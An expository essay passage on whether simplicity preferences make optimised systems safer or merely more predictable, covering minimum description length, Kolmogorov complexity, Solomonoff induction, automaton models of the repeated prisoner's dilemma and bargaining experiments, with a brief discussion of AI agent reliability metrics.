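# Do simplicity penalties make optimised systems safer, or only more predictable?

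## What does it mean to choose the simplest of several good solutions?

A preference for simplicity, often called Occam's razor, is a rule for choosing between answers that perform equally well or fit the evidence equally well. Scientists apply it informally when two theories account for the same observations. Statisticians build it into their formulas for selecting models, and game theorists use it to narrow down what rational players might do. In machine learning, engineers deliberately add it to training objectives, and some of it seems to come with the training methods whether or not anyone wants it. In each case, an optimisation process has more than one good outcome. Here, "solution" means any such outcome, including an equilibrium of a game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) and an optimum of a training objective (a version of a model that scores at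 least as well as any other).

Take a small game. Ana and Ben have lunch every working day at either a noodle bar or a bakery. Ana gets 2 points from a shared lunch at the noodle bar and 1 from a shared lunch at the bakery. For Ben it is the other way round, and a lunch alone is worth nothing to either of them. Going to the noodle bar every day is an equilibrium, since whoever wandered off alone would lose by it. Alternating between the two places is an equilibrium for the same reason, and both plans yield 3 points a day in total. But the fixed plan needs no memory, while the alternating plan obliges each of them to remember where they ate yesterday. A chooser who ranks plans by memory will therefore throw out the alternating plan, which happens to be the fair one. Nor does that finish the job, because the bakery every day is exactly as simple as the noodle bar every day. (Game theorists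 also build the comparison into the players, so that each one minds the size of their own strategy, and this can change which plans are equilibria in the first place.)

Learning from data raises the same difficulty. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a string of zeros. After ten zeros, a program that prints zeros for ever fits the data perfectly, and so does one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, but they disagree on the eleventh bit. There are always any number of such rivals, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more practical case, in which a program learns to tell water birds from land birds. If every water bird in the training photographs is on water and every land bird is on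 land, a rule that reads the background and a rule that reads the bird both classify every photograph correctly, but the background rule will misclassify a duck on a lawn.

### Penalty, tie-break and prior

The bluntest way to favour the simpler candidate is to put a price on complexity. With a complexity penalty, one selects the hypothesis h that minimises

loss(h) + λ × complexity(h),

where the loss measures how badly h performs and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of complexity. Suppose rule A makes 2 errors on the training cases and has complexity 10, while rule B makes no errors and has complexity 15. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 7 and 7.5, so A wins, and the learner has accepted two errors for the sake of a simpler rule. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 3 and 1.5, and B wins. The break-even price is 0.4. Statisticians call this sort of trade regularisation, and they use it mainly to stop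 a flexible model from fitting the noise in its data.

The most familiar simplicity penalty in neural networks is weight decay. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and weight decay adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of their squares, (λ/2) × Σw². Under plain gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the loss, this term multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. A weight that does nothing to reduce the original loss therefore shrinks towards zero.

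Unlike a penalty, a simplicity tie-break compares performance first and considers complexity only where performance is equal. Rule B then beats rule A however complicated B is, because B makes fewer errors. Game theorists call this a lexicographic cost, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. Sterkenburg and colleagues keep the word "regularisation" for cases where a learner gives up some fit. They describe the choice among perfect fits as a matter of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to one hypothesis when another fits the data equally well. For a finite list of candidates, a penalty becomes a tie-break once λ is below the smallest nonzero gap in performance divided by the largest gap in complexity, because complexity can then never overturn a difference in performance.

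So a tie-break, unlike a penalty, cannot reduce measured performance, but it can reduce performance that nobody measured. Both of Neth's programs are correct on the first ten bits, so choosing the shorter one loses no accuracy there. Whether that choice reduces accuracy on the eleventh bit depends on where the string came from.

The remaining method expresses the preference as a probability. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives simpler hypotheses more weight before any data come in. The weight of a hypothesis h is usually proportional to 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is its description length, the number of bits needed to write h in a chosen language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior odds favour a 10-bit hypothesis over a 15-bit one by 2⁵, or 32, to 1.

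### Why the most probable hypothesis is also the shortest message

The powers of two in that prior come from coding theory. Suppose a sender writes hypotheses in a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a codeword ends. The codeword lengths then satisfy the Kraft inequality, meaning that the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. The values of 2^(−length) can therefore serve as probabilities. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats code lengths and probabilities as interchangeable, with shorter codewords corresponding to higher probabilities.

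Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after the data D have come in:

P(h | D) is proportional to 2^(−L(h)) × P(D | h).

Take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse the sign. Making P(h | D) as large as possible is then the same as making

L(h) − log₂ P(D | h)

as small as possible. The second term is also a number of bits. It is the length of the message that conveys the data to somebody who already knows h, under the best code for data that follow h. A hypothesis that predicts the data well makes this message short, and one that predicts them with certainty makes it zero.

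The sum is the length of a two-part code, and choosing the hypothesis that minimises it is the original form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs of a data set. The sender transmits a hypothesis, then the labels encoded using that hypothesis. The hypothesis that gives the shortest total message is also the most probable one under the corresponding prior. This corresponds to the penalty above when the loss is measured in bits and λ equals 1.

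Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to points. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through them all. It leaves no errors to describe, but the sender must spell out n coefficients. A straight line needs only two coefficients but may leave large errors. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the shortest total description.

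If the 10-bit and 15-bit hypotheses both predict every observation with certainty, the second term is zero for each, and the odds stay at 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, however much data of the same kind is added. If instead the 15-bit hypothesis matches the true pattern and the 10-bit one is slightly off, so that encoding the data with it takes an extra 0.1 bits per case on average, the totals are level after about 50 cases. After 100, the longer hypothesis's total is 5 bits lower, and the odds are 32 to 1 in its favour.

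That extra cost per case has a name, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If cases really follow a distribution P and one encodes them as though they followed Q, the average number of wasted bits per case is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

For a fair coin encoded as though it landed heads three times in four, the KL divergence is about 0.21 bits a toss. It is zero only when P and Q agree, and it is not symmetrical, since swapping the two coins gives about 0.19 bits. Marty and colleagues write the expected two-part code length as the bits for the model plus N times the KL divergence, where N is the number of training cases. This leaves out a term that is the same for every candidate. For a given model, the first part is fixed and the second grows with N, so a rule's accuracy matters more relative to its shortness as the data set grows.

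A simplicity prior lets a forecaster average over many hypotheses, whereas choosing the shortest message selects only one. Suppose one 10-bit rule predicts that the next bit is a zero, 64 different 15-bit rules predict a one, and all of them fit the data so far perfectly. The 10-bit rule is the most probable single rule, but the 64 longer rules together have twice its weight, so a forecaster who averages over all the rules gives a one a two-thirds chance. Choosing the simplest rule and weighting rules by simplicity can therefore give opposite forecasts from the same prior.

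The weakness of the two-part code is L(h), the code length of the hypothesis. Grünwald shows that the data term has only one reasonable code, but hypotheses have endlessly many, and a hypothesis that is long under one may be short under another. The code has to be chosen before the data are seen. He points out that if a statistician may redesign it for each sample size, some codes make MDL return the best-fitting hypothesis and overfit however much data there is. Later versions of MDL assign a single code to a whole family of hypotheses, such as all third-degree polynomials, which removes much of the arbitrariness for well-behaved families. Grünwald sees the preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples that can be clever even when the truth is complicated, so he rejects the idea that MDL assumes a simple world.

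### What the complexity term counts

Description length is one of several measures of complexity. For a strategy in a repeated game, the natural measure is the number of internal conditions, or states, that a machine needs to play it. Going to the noodle bar every day takes one state, and alternating takes two. For a neural network, one can add up the squares of the weights, as weight decay does, or count either the nonzero weights or the units that switch on for a given input. For any computation, one can count the steps, which is its running time.

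Different measures of simplicity can favour different solutions. A short program, whose length barely grows with n, can compute the first n digits of π, but it takes a long time to run. A table of the same digits is longer but quick to consult. The sum of a network's squared weights can differ even between networks that compute the same function. In a network built from the common type of unit that outputs either zero or its own input, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out generally changes the sum but not what the network computes.

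Counting adjustable parameters is not a reliable way to measure simplicity either. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but infinite capacity in the standard technical sense, meaning that some value of α reproduces any given pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. Grünwald reports a milder case from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on stimulus. Stevens' law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), have two parameters each. When Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, with random noise, and fitted both laws to each sample, Stevens' law still fitted better in 67% of the trials.

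For a trained network, even the description length is hard to determine. Writing out every weight in full takes an enormous number of bits, and Shaw and colleagues note that many networks compress to far fewer. One way to avoid this problem is to use the prequential code, which doesn't require writing down the weights. One trains the network on the first block of data, counts the bits needed to encode the next block's labels using its predictions, then retrains with that block included and repeats the process for the remaining blocks. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the bits that the final network needs for the same labels from the total, and use the difference, which they call the regret, as L(h).

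### The shortest program, and the language it is in

Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to make description length as general as possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and then stop. A universal computer is one that can run any program if it gets the right instructions. A sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 over and over has a low K, since one line of code prints it. A sequence of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Grünwald explains that this is because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences of that length, so a code fixed in advance has less than a one in a million chance of shortening such a sequence by more than 20 bits.

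No program can compute K(x) for every x. If we run all programs in order of length until one prints x, some of the shorter ones will still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. This is the halting problem. A search can find short programs that print x, each of which sets an upper limit on K(x), but it can't in general establish that no shorter one exists. The usual substitute, which Shaw and colleagues also use, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within set limits on steps and memory. This length is computable, and it falls towards K(x), give or take a constant, as the limits rise.

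The length of the shortest program that prints x, written K, also depends on the choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest such program in language B is 1,000 bits long. Putting an interpreter for B, written in language A, in front of it gives a program in A that prints x. If the interpreter is c bits long, K in language A is at most K in language B plus c. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) emphasises that c depends on the two languages and not on x. The same argument works in the other direction. This result is called the invariance theorem, and it implies that the choice of language makes a negligible difference for very long data.

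The choice of language may decide which of two hypotheses counts as simpler. A change of language can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c bits and shorten the other by up to c, so the gap between them can move by as much as 2c. An interpreter can easily take hundreds or thousands of bits, and the gap in the example above was 5. Neth gives an example with two kinds of universal machine. On a "natural" one, an endless run of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" one, whose basic operations make the switch to ones easy to express, the second sequence has the shorter program. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to cover things that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is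 the shorter hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the general result that, for a short sequence and any finite continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation.

Defenders answer that the disagreement fades as data accumulate, and the *Treatise* adds that supplying existing scientific knowledge before the new observations can reduce it from the start. Neth accepts the convergence result but objects that it holds for the ideal prior, which nobody can compute, and that the computable approximations to that prior do not always converge with one another. His conclusion looks right for practical purposes. It matters most when there are few relevant observations and a great deal depends on one new case, because the choice of language then determines a good part of the answer.

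The ideal prior in question is the universal or Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. The non-technical guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines it by a thought experiment: feed a universal computer with the results of fair coin flips as its program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with the string x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that yield an output beginning with x, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter program already on the list. A string gets more weight if a short program produces it, and also if many programs do. To predict, one keeps every program that agrees with the data and lets them vote by weight. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as Bayes' rule with a likelihood of either 0 or 1, which means that a program drops out at its first mistake.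 No amount of brevity can buy back an error, so in this setting the prior resembles a tie-break more than a penalty. It inherits both troubles of Kolmogorov complexity, since nobody can compute it and it changes with the machine.

### Safe, and several kinds of predictable

A system is safe if its expected harm is low, including in cases unlike those it was trained on. Expected harm is the sum, over all bad outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a narrower measure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent violates a constraint and the average severity when it does. They leave out deliberate attacks and wider questions about an agent's values. They don't average the score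 with their other measures of reliability, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still get a good average. The safety score alone can mislead in the same way, since an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a violation of the lowest severity (0.25) in 4% of them.

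"Predictable" is harder to define, because people use it for three different properties. The first is that repeating the optimisation, from another random starting point or with other players, produces the same solution. The second is that an observer can correctly forecast how the system will behave on new cases. The third is that the system's behaviour varies little. A system can have one of these properties without another. An encryption program with a fixed secret key is identical on every machine that runs it, but nobody without the key can forecast its output. A thermostat switches on and off all day, but anyone with a thermometer can forecast when. A system that has given the same answer every day for a year has varied very little, but that is poor evidence of how it will answer a new kind of question.

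Rabanser and colleagues use "predictable" in yet another sense, to describe an agent whose reported confidence matches how often it succeeds. They call steadiness "consistency". The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats consistency, predictability and safety as separate questions, for ordinary classifiers as well as agents. The formula for consistency of outcomes in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* shows why they should be separate. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

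A hospital pump's controller might calculate each dose by multiplying the patient's weight by a constant whose decimal point is one place too far to the right. The rule is very short, and every pump in the series uses it. Anyone who has read it can predict the dose for a new patient, which will always be ten times too large. The pump is predictable in all the senses relevant to selection, forecasting and steadiness, but it would kill people. A nurse who knew the rule could correct the dose or unplug the machine, so the forecast is useful if someone makes it in time and acts on it. Adding a second line of code to refuse any dose above a fixed maximum would make the controller more complex but much safer.

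## Does choosing the simplest equilibrium make players behave better?

A pump's dose limit has no effect on an ordinary day, so an engineer who deletes all the code the pump doesn't normally use will delete the limit too. Threats in game theory can be lost in the same way. Two people may cooperate only because each could punish the other for cheating, and if the threat works, neither has to carry it out. In the 1980s economists began to study players who dislike complexity and can drop any part of their strategy that they aren't using. In the best-known version of the theory, the players drop their threats and steady cooperation collapses. Later authors changed the measure of complexity, or the way players weigh it, and some of them found that cooperation could survive.

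### The machine game

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and they receive these points, with Ana's first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana gets more by defecting whatever Ben does (5 points instead of 3 if he cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if he defects), and the same is true for Ben. If they play once, they both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

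If they play for ever and care about their average points per round, they can do better. For example, they can both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. Each then averages 3 points. Ana could take 5 points in one round by defecting, but she would get at most 1 in every later round, so her long-run average would drop to at most 1.

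Play is hard to forecast because threats can sustain almost any arrangement. According to what economists call the folk theorem, every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets at least the 1 point that constant defection guarantees. These outcomes include 3 points each, 1 point each, and a lopsided deal in which both cooperate on odd days and only Ana defects on even days, so she averages 4 and Ben 1.5.

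In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) assumes that players dislike complexity. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, to play the whole game. Each state fixes a move and a rule for which state comes next, depending on what the opponent just did. Constant defection needs one state. Grim trigger needs two, because it cooperates in the first until the opponent defects, then moves to the second and defects forever. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, also needs two.

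Rubinstein's players want the highest average payoff and, between machines with the same payoff, prefer the one with fewer states. He motivates this preference with a tiny fee that a player pays each round for every state in the machine, including states it never enters.

Counting states is a less arbitrary measure of complexity than it looks. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity Repeated Games* (1988) defines a strategy's complexity as the number of different strategies it can turn into as the game unfolds, and finds that this equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play it. Grim trigger has a complexity of two because it can only remain itself or turn into permanent defection. But the count leaves out how complicated the rules for moving between states are, and Rubinstein calls his own measure naive.

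### Why players drop the threat

Suppose Ana and Ben both use grim trigger. They cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its punishment state. Under the tie-break, Ana prefers to switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, because she still averages 3 points a round and uses one fewer state. Ana's new machine can't punish Ben, so he switches to constant defection and gets 5 points a round while she gets 0. Her best reply is to defect as well. They end up with one-state machines that earn 1 point each per round, and neither player can get more points or use fewer states by switching again. Tit for tat fails in the same way, because two copies of it never defect against each other.

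Neither player makes a mistake, because each change is the best reply to the machine the other player has at the time. But Ana holds Ben's machine fixed in her calculation, so she ignores the only thing her punishment state was doing, which was to influence Ben's choice of machine. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly. His theorem is no evidence for that analogy, but the mechanism is easy to recognise.

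A threat can survive if it relies on states that the player needs anyway. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns at defecting alone, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5. Ana's machine has two states. In the first it defects, and it moves to the second only if Ben cooperates. In the second it cooperates, then returns to the first whatever Ben does. Ben has the same machine but starts it in the cooperating state. If he refuses to cooperate when it is his turn, Ana's machine stays in its first state and keeps defecting, and he gets 1 point a round. Ana also uses that state for her own profitable turns, so she has no reason to drop it. Ben can't use a simpler machine without lowering his average either, since the best he can do with a single state is 1.5.

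Ranking plans by memory eliminated alternation in the lunch game, but alternation survives in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because each player's memory deters the other from deviating. It is still worse than mutual cooperation, giving the players a combined 5 points a round instead of 6. Rubinstein proves that steady mutual cooperation is not a solution under the strict solution concept he uses. The players either defect forever or divide the rounds between the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, so that each averages more than constant defection would give.

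One step in the proof shows that, in equilibrium, the two players always change their moves together. Suppose instead that Ana's machine changes its move from one round to the next while Ben's makes the same move in both. If Ben uses two separate states for those rounds, one of them only helps him keep count. He can merge them and wait for Ana's change to tell him when to move on, which saves him a state. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) lays out another step, that neither player needs more states than the opponent has. The current state of the opponent's machine determines everything it will do from then on, so a best reply only has to keep track of that state.

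If both players must change moves together, their moves in a repeating cycle of the prisoner's dilemma must either match in every round or differ in every round. These two patterns are the diagonals of the payoff table. The deal that gives Ana 4 points and Ben 1.5 mixes them, so it can't be an equilibrium. Ben cooperates in every round of that deal, which takes only one state, and a one-state machine can't stop Ana from defecting in every round.

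Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, prove that in symmetric games with two moves per player, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals. They also find that payoffs on the main diagonal, which includes mutual cooperation, are always attainable. The earlier result that steady cooperation is impossible differs because it relies on Rubinstein's earlier solution concept, which lets players discard parts of their machines after the game has begun.

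### Showing the threat first

Players can avoid having an unused punishment state by using it once at the beginning. In the construction that Hernández and Solan attribute to Abreu and Rubinstein, both players start by defecting for many rounds, with a separate state for each round. They then repeat their regular cycle, and any deviation can send a machine back to its first state. Hernández and Solan suggest reading the opening defections as a signal of strength.

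With the payoffs in the table, three states are enough:

- State 1 defects. If the opponent defects, the machine goes to state 2, and otherwise it stays.
- State 2 defects. If the opponent defects, the machine goes to state 3, and otherwise it returns to state 1.
- State 3 cooperates. If the opponent cooperates, the machine stays, and otherwise it returns to state 1.

Two copies of this machine defect for two rounds and then cooperate forever. The first two rounds don't affect the average over an infinite game, so both players average 3 points per round. If Ben defects after cooperation has begun, he gets 5 points, but then only 1 point in each of the next two rounds before Ana's machine cooperates again. Repeating this gives him 7 points every three rounds, an average of about 2.3 per round.

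Ben can't save a state either. To bring Ana's machine to state 3 and keep it there, he has to defect twice in a row and then cooperate. Ana defects in both of those rounds, so a machine with only one defecting state would make the same move after the second as after the first. Both players therefore need all three states. A single round of punishment would not have been enough with these payoffs, because a player who always defected would get 5 and 1 in turn, which averages 3 and takes only one state.

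Rubinstein's 1986 solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, rules out this pair of machines. It requires each machine to be optimal at every stage of the game, as well as at the start. From the third round on, both machines are in state 3, so Ana no longer needs states 1 and 2 and can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates. She still averages 3, but the threat is gone, so Ben can exploit her. Cooperation then breaks down as it did with grim trigger, but two rounds later. Under this concept, a solution can contain only states that the players keep returning to.

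Which version applies depends on whether the players can remove unused parts of their machines during the game. Two firms that sign a long contract with penalty clauses have committed to a whole machine, because the clauses stay in force even if nobody invokes them. A government that reviews its budget every year can remove parts as it goes, for example by abolishing an inspectorate that has found nothing recently.

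Suppose players lose c points for each state in their machine, instead of using simplicity only to break ties. Against the three-state machine, a copy of it then earns 3 − 3c and constant defection earns 7/3 − c. Cooperation is the better reply only while c is below a third of a point, and a longer punishment of the same design doesn't raise that limit. Hernández and Solan show that for small enough penalties, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as under the tie-break, provided that players can't choose their machines at random.

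### Counting something other than states

*On Kolmogorov complexity and the costs of carrying out strategies* defines a strategy's complexity so generally that many alternative definitions are special cases. This is useful for comparing measures, but someone still has to decide what makes a strategy hard for a given player to carry out, and that choice can reverse the result.

Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, look at the transitions between states. According to Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, their measure accounts for how much a strategy has to monitor the opponent. It can therefore rank two machines with the same number of states. In state 3, the three-state machine above checks every round whether Ben has cooperated, and he always has. Ana could instead use a machine that runs through the same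 three states and then stays in the last one whatever Ben does, which needs no monitoring. If monitoring counts against a machine, she prefers this one, and Ben can then defect against her for ever, earning 5 points a round. Showing the punishment at the start gives the players a reason to keep the punishment states, but no reason to keep checking for defection.

Computer simulations also suggest that the effect of a penalty depends on what it penalises. In one simulation, a genetic algorithm (a program that copies, recombines and mutates whatever scores well) evolved machines to play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. The machines defected often at first but came to cooperate. Penalising the machines' size broke down this cooperation, but penalising how often they switched states did not. This is probably because a machine that has settled into cooperation hardly ever switches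 states, so it can keep a threat it isn't using without adding to the second penalty.

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, reach the most favourable result for simplicity. They modify the usual test of evolutionary stability to ask which populations of machines could resist a small group of mutants. Only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, pass their test. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

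*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) applies the standard test to the same kind of game and gets the opposite result. The only evolutionarily stable machine is the one-state machine that always defects. Volij attributes the disagreement to the point at which complexity enters the comparison.

Suppose 99% of the machines in a population always defect and 1% play grim trigger. A grim trigger machine loses one round to a defector and then defects as well, so it averages 1 point against defectors, just as they do against one another. Against its own kind it averages 3. Overall it averages 1.02 and the defectors average 1. Binmore and Samuelson's test compares these population averages first and looks at complexity only if they are equal, so grim trigger can invade. The standard test counts grim trigger's one extra state as a handicap in every match, including the large majority in which it earns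 the same as a defector. However small that handicap is, it outweighs what the invaders gain from meeting one another if they are rare enough.

Volij shows that no larger machine passes the standard test. For any machine with two or more states, there is a mutant with equally many states that makes the same sequence of moves whatever its opponent does. The mutant does exactly as well as the original against both the original and copies of itself, so nothing prevents it from spreading. But constant defection exploits the mutant, which can't punish defection because it ignores its opponent's moves. Volij gets the same outcome from a learning model that caps the machines' size. In each round, every player samples some of the others' recent choices and picks a best reply. With probability one, the whole population ends up defecting.

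He also points out that the modified test can approve a machine even when a player facing only copies of it would do just as well with a smaller one, which means the machine isn't an equilibrium. This is a good reason to be careful with the optimistic result, but neither proof addresses the factual question of how real populations weigh complexity.

*Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity* (Cooper, 1996) changes Binmore and Samuelson's setting so that complexity lowers a player's payoff instead of only breaking ties. Cooper gets a folk theorem instead of their single outcome. According to Volij, machines playing the prisoner's dilemma can then approximate any average payoff between those of permanent defection and full cooperation. Volij disagrees that the complexity penalty explains the difference, and attributes it to Cooper's weaker test of stability, which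 tolerates mutants that do equally well.

Mistakes can change the outcome too, because a machine may then need a state that it would otherwise never use. Suppose Ben's machine plays grim trigger and Ana's defects by accident. Ben's will defect from then on. Ana then gets 0 points a round if her machine can only cooperate, but 1 if it has a punishment state. Volij reports that Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) studied the machine game with mistakes and found that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome. A low rate of mistakes may therefore lead players to keep safeguards that they would discard if mistakes never happened.

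Hernández and Solan's own contribution is to combine a penalty on memory with random choice. Each player's utility is the average payoff minus c for every state in their machine, and each player may pick at random among many machines of the same size. Hernández and Solan then let c shrink towards zero. The players begin with a punishment phase, as before. They then go through a long "babbling" phase, which is a predetermined sequence of moves. Finally, they play the regular cycle that gives them their target payoffs, and their machines reuse some of the babbling states to do so.

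A reused state has to accept two different moves from the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could cheat in them without triggering the punishment. She doesn't know, because the machine was drawn at random. She could find out by experiment, but only with a very large machine. If simplicity only breaks ties, she would build one for any gain in points, however small. If every state carries a penalty, the penalty for such a large machine outweighs what she would gain by cheating. Hernández and Solan therefore recover every feasible outcome in which both players get more than they can secure alone, including the deal that gives Ana 4 points and Ben 1.5, provided the set of such outcomes isn't too thin.

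A real penalty on complexity can protect an agreement by making loopholes not worth looking for. But the recovered outcomes range from full cooperation to little better than permanent defection, and a theory that allows all of them predicts very little. Permanent defection is also very hard for a complexity penalty to remove, because it can't be made any simpler. It takes one state, requires no monitoring and doesn't rely on a threat.

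### Simplifying with an eye on the other player

Chen proposes a different fix, which keeps the same penalty on complexity but changes what a player considers before simplifying. In his "lean equilibrium", the players' strategies form an equilibrium when only payoffs count, and no player can switch to a simpler strategy without destroying that equilibrium. In Rubinstein's model, Ana drops a state whenever her own payoff stays the same, whereas in Chen's she also considers whether the change would give Ben a reason to behave differently.

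Two grim trigger machines pass this test. Any simpler machine has one state, and the only one-state machine that keeps Ana's average at 3 always cooperates. If she switched to it, Ben would gain by defecting, so the new pair would not be an equilibrium. She therefore keeps her punishment state. Chen shows that, under mild conditions, for every ordinary equilibrium there is a lean one that is no more complex for any player.

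The lopsided deals also return in Chen's framework, at least when the complexity measure leaves out pure threat states. Ben could carry out his side of the 4 and 1.5 deal with a machine that always cooperates, but then Ana would defect every day instead of every other day. He therefore keeps a machine that counts the days and punishes any extra defection. Leaving threat states out of the count would by itself have made grim trigger an equilibrium again, since dropping an uncounted state doesn't reduce a machine's measured complexity.

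Chen's criterion, lean equilibrium, rules out fewer equilibria than the one it replaces. He proves that every equilibrium that survives Rubinstein and Abreu's tie-break is also lean, including permanent defection. Ana and Ben can therefore cooperate in a lean equilibrium, but the criterion doesn't predict whether they will. Applying it also takes more reasoning, because Ana has to work out how Ben would respond to a part's absence before she knows whether it is safe to remove. A pruning rule that compares only her score and the size of her machine doesn't account for Ben's response.

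### The simplest equilibrium as a meeting point

Simplicity can also help players find the same equilibrium. Two people who have to make matching choices without talking do well to look for an option that stands out to both of them. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, and the simplest equilibrium is a natural candidate. Choosing it helps the players match, which may or may not be good for everyone affected. But simplicity helps them match only if it singles out one option. In the lunch game it doesn't, so Ana and Ben could each adopt a simple plan and still eat alone every day.

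In *The Simplest Equilibrium of a Majority-Rule Division Game*, Baron and Kalai (1993) apply an automaton measure of complexity to a game in which a group divides a cake by majority vote. The simplest equilibria are ones that Baron and Ferejohn described in 1989, in which the proposer wins a majority by giving away as little of the cake as possible.

Suppose three players are dividing a cake, each has the same chance of making the next proposal after a rejection, and nobody minds waiting. Each player can then expect a third of the cake on average if a proposal is rejected. The proposer therefore keeps two-thirds and offers a third to one other player, who accepts. The remaining player gets nothing. In games of this kind, strategies that respond to the history of the bargaining can support many other divisions, so the preference for simplicity makes the prediction much more precise.

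Choosing the simplest equilibrium does not make the outcome fairer. An equal split is at least as easy to describe as two-thirds, one-third and nothing, but it isn't stable among players with no memory, because a proposer could cut one player out and keep that player's share. To deter this, the others would need a more complex strategy that remembers the offence and punishes it later. A simple outcome may therefore need complex strategies to support it, as steady cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma.

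Experiments suggest that people are drawn to the simple outcome. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three students divide a prize by majority vote, in games that lasted one, two or three rounds. In theory, such games can end in a very unequal split. In the paper's introductory example, Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar. Alice makes the first proposal, Bob the second and Carol the third. If all three proposals fail, Alice receives a default payment of 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40. In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, and Carol would get nothing. Carol therefore has nothing to lose in the first round, and in equilibrium she votes for a proposal that gives Alice the whole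 dollar.

The students did not play like this. In the three-round games, the first proposer ended up with less than half of the prize on average. Many proposals bought the vote of one player in a weak bargaining position and gave the third player next to nothing. Among such proposals at the California Institute of Technology, the proposer's average share fell from 77% in one-round games to just over 50% in three-round games. The fraction of these proposals that split the money about equally between the proposer and the player whose vote was bought rose from 9% to 62%. At the University of California, Irvine, where students have lower average scores in mathematics, that fraction rose from 12% to 90% in the three-round games with a known order of proposers.

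Kindness can't fully explain the proposers' equal offers, because they took large shares when the game was easy to analyse. In the longer games it was hard to see who was weak, and the players voting on proposals began to care about fairness. Agranov and colleagues found that this made offering a weak partner an equal share close to the best choice for a self-interested proposer.

These games lasted at most three rounds, so they do not directly test Baron and Kalai's equilibrium, and nobody counted the states in the students' strategies. But they are relevant to the idea of simplicity as a focal point. When the students could no longer work out the equilibrium, many converged on an easily recognised division that was fairer than the one the theory predicts. A forecaster who looked for the equilibrium with the simplest strategies would have expected more unequal offers than the students made.

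## When does a preference for simplicity help a learner predict new cases?

The case for simplicity is stronger in the theory of learning from data, where a theorem limits how much worse a short rule can do on new cases than on the cases used to choose it. But the theorem depends on conditions that are easy to forget, and it would apply equally to a learner who preferred complicated rules.

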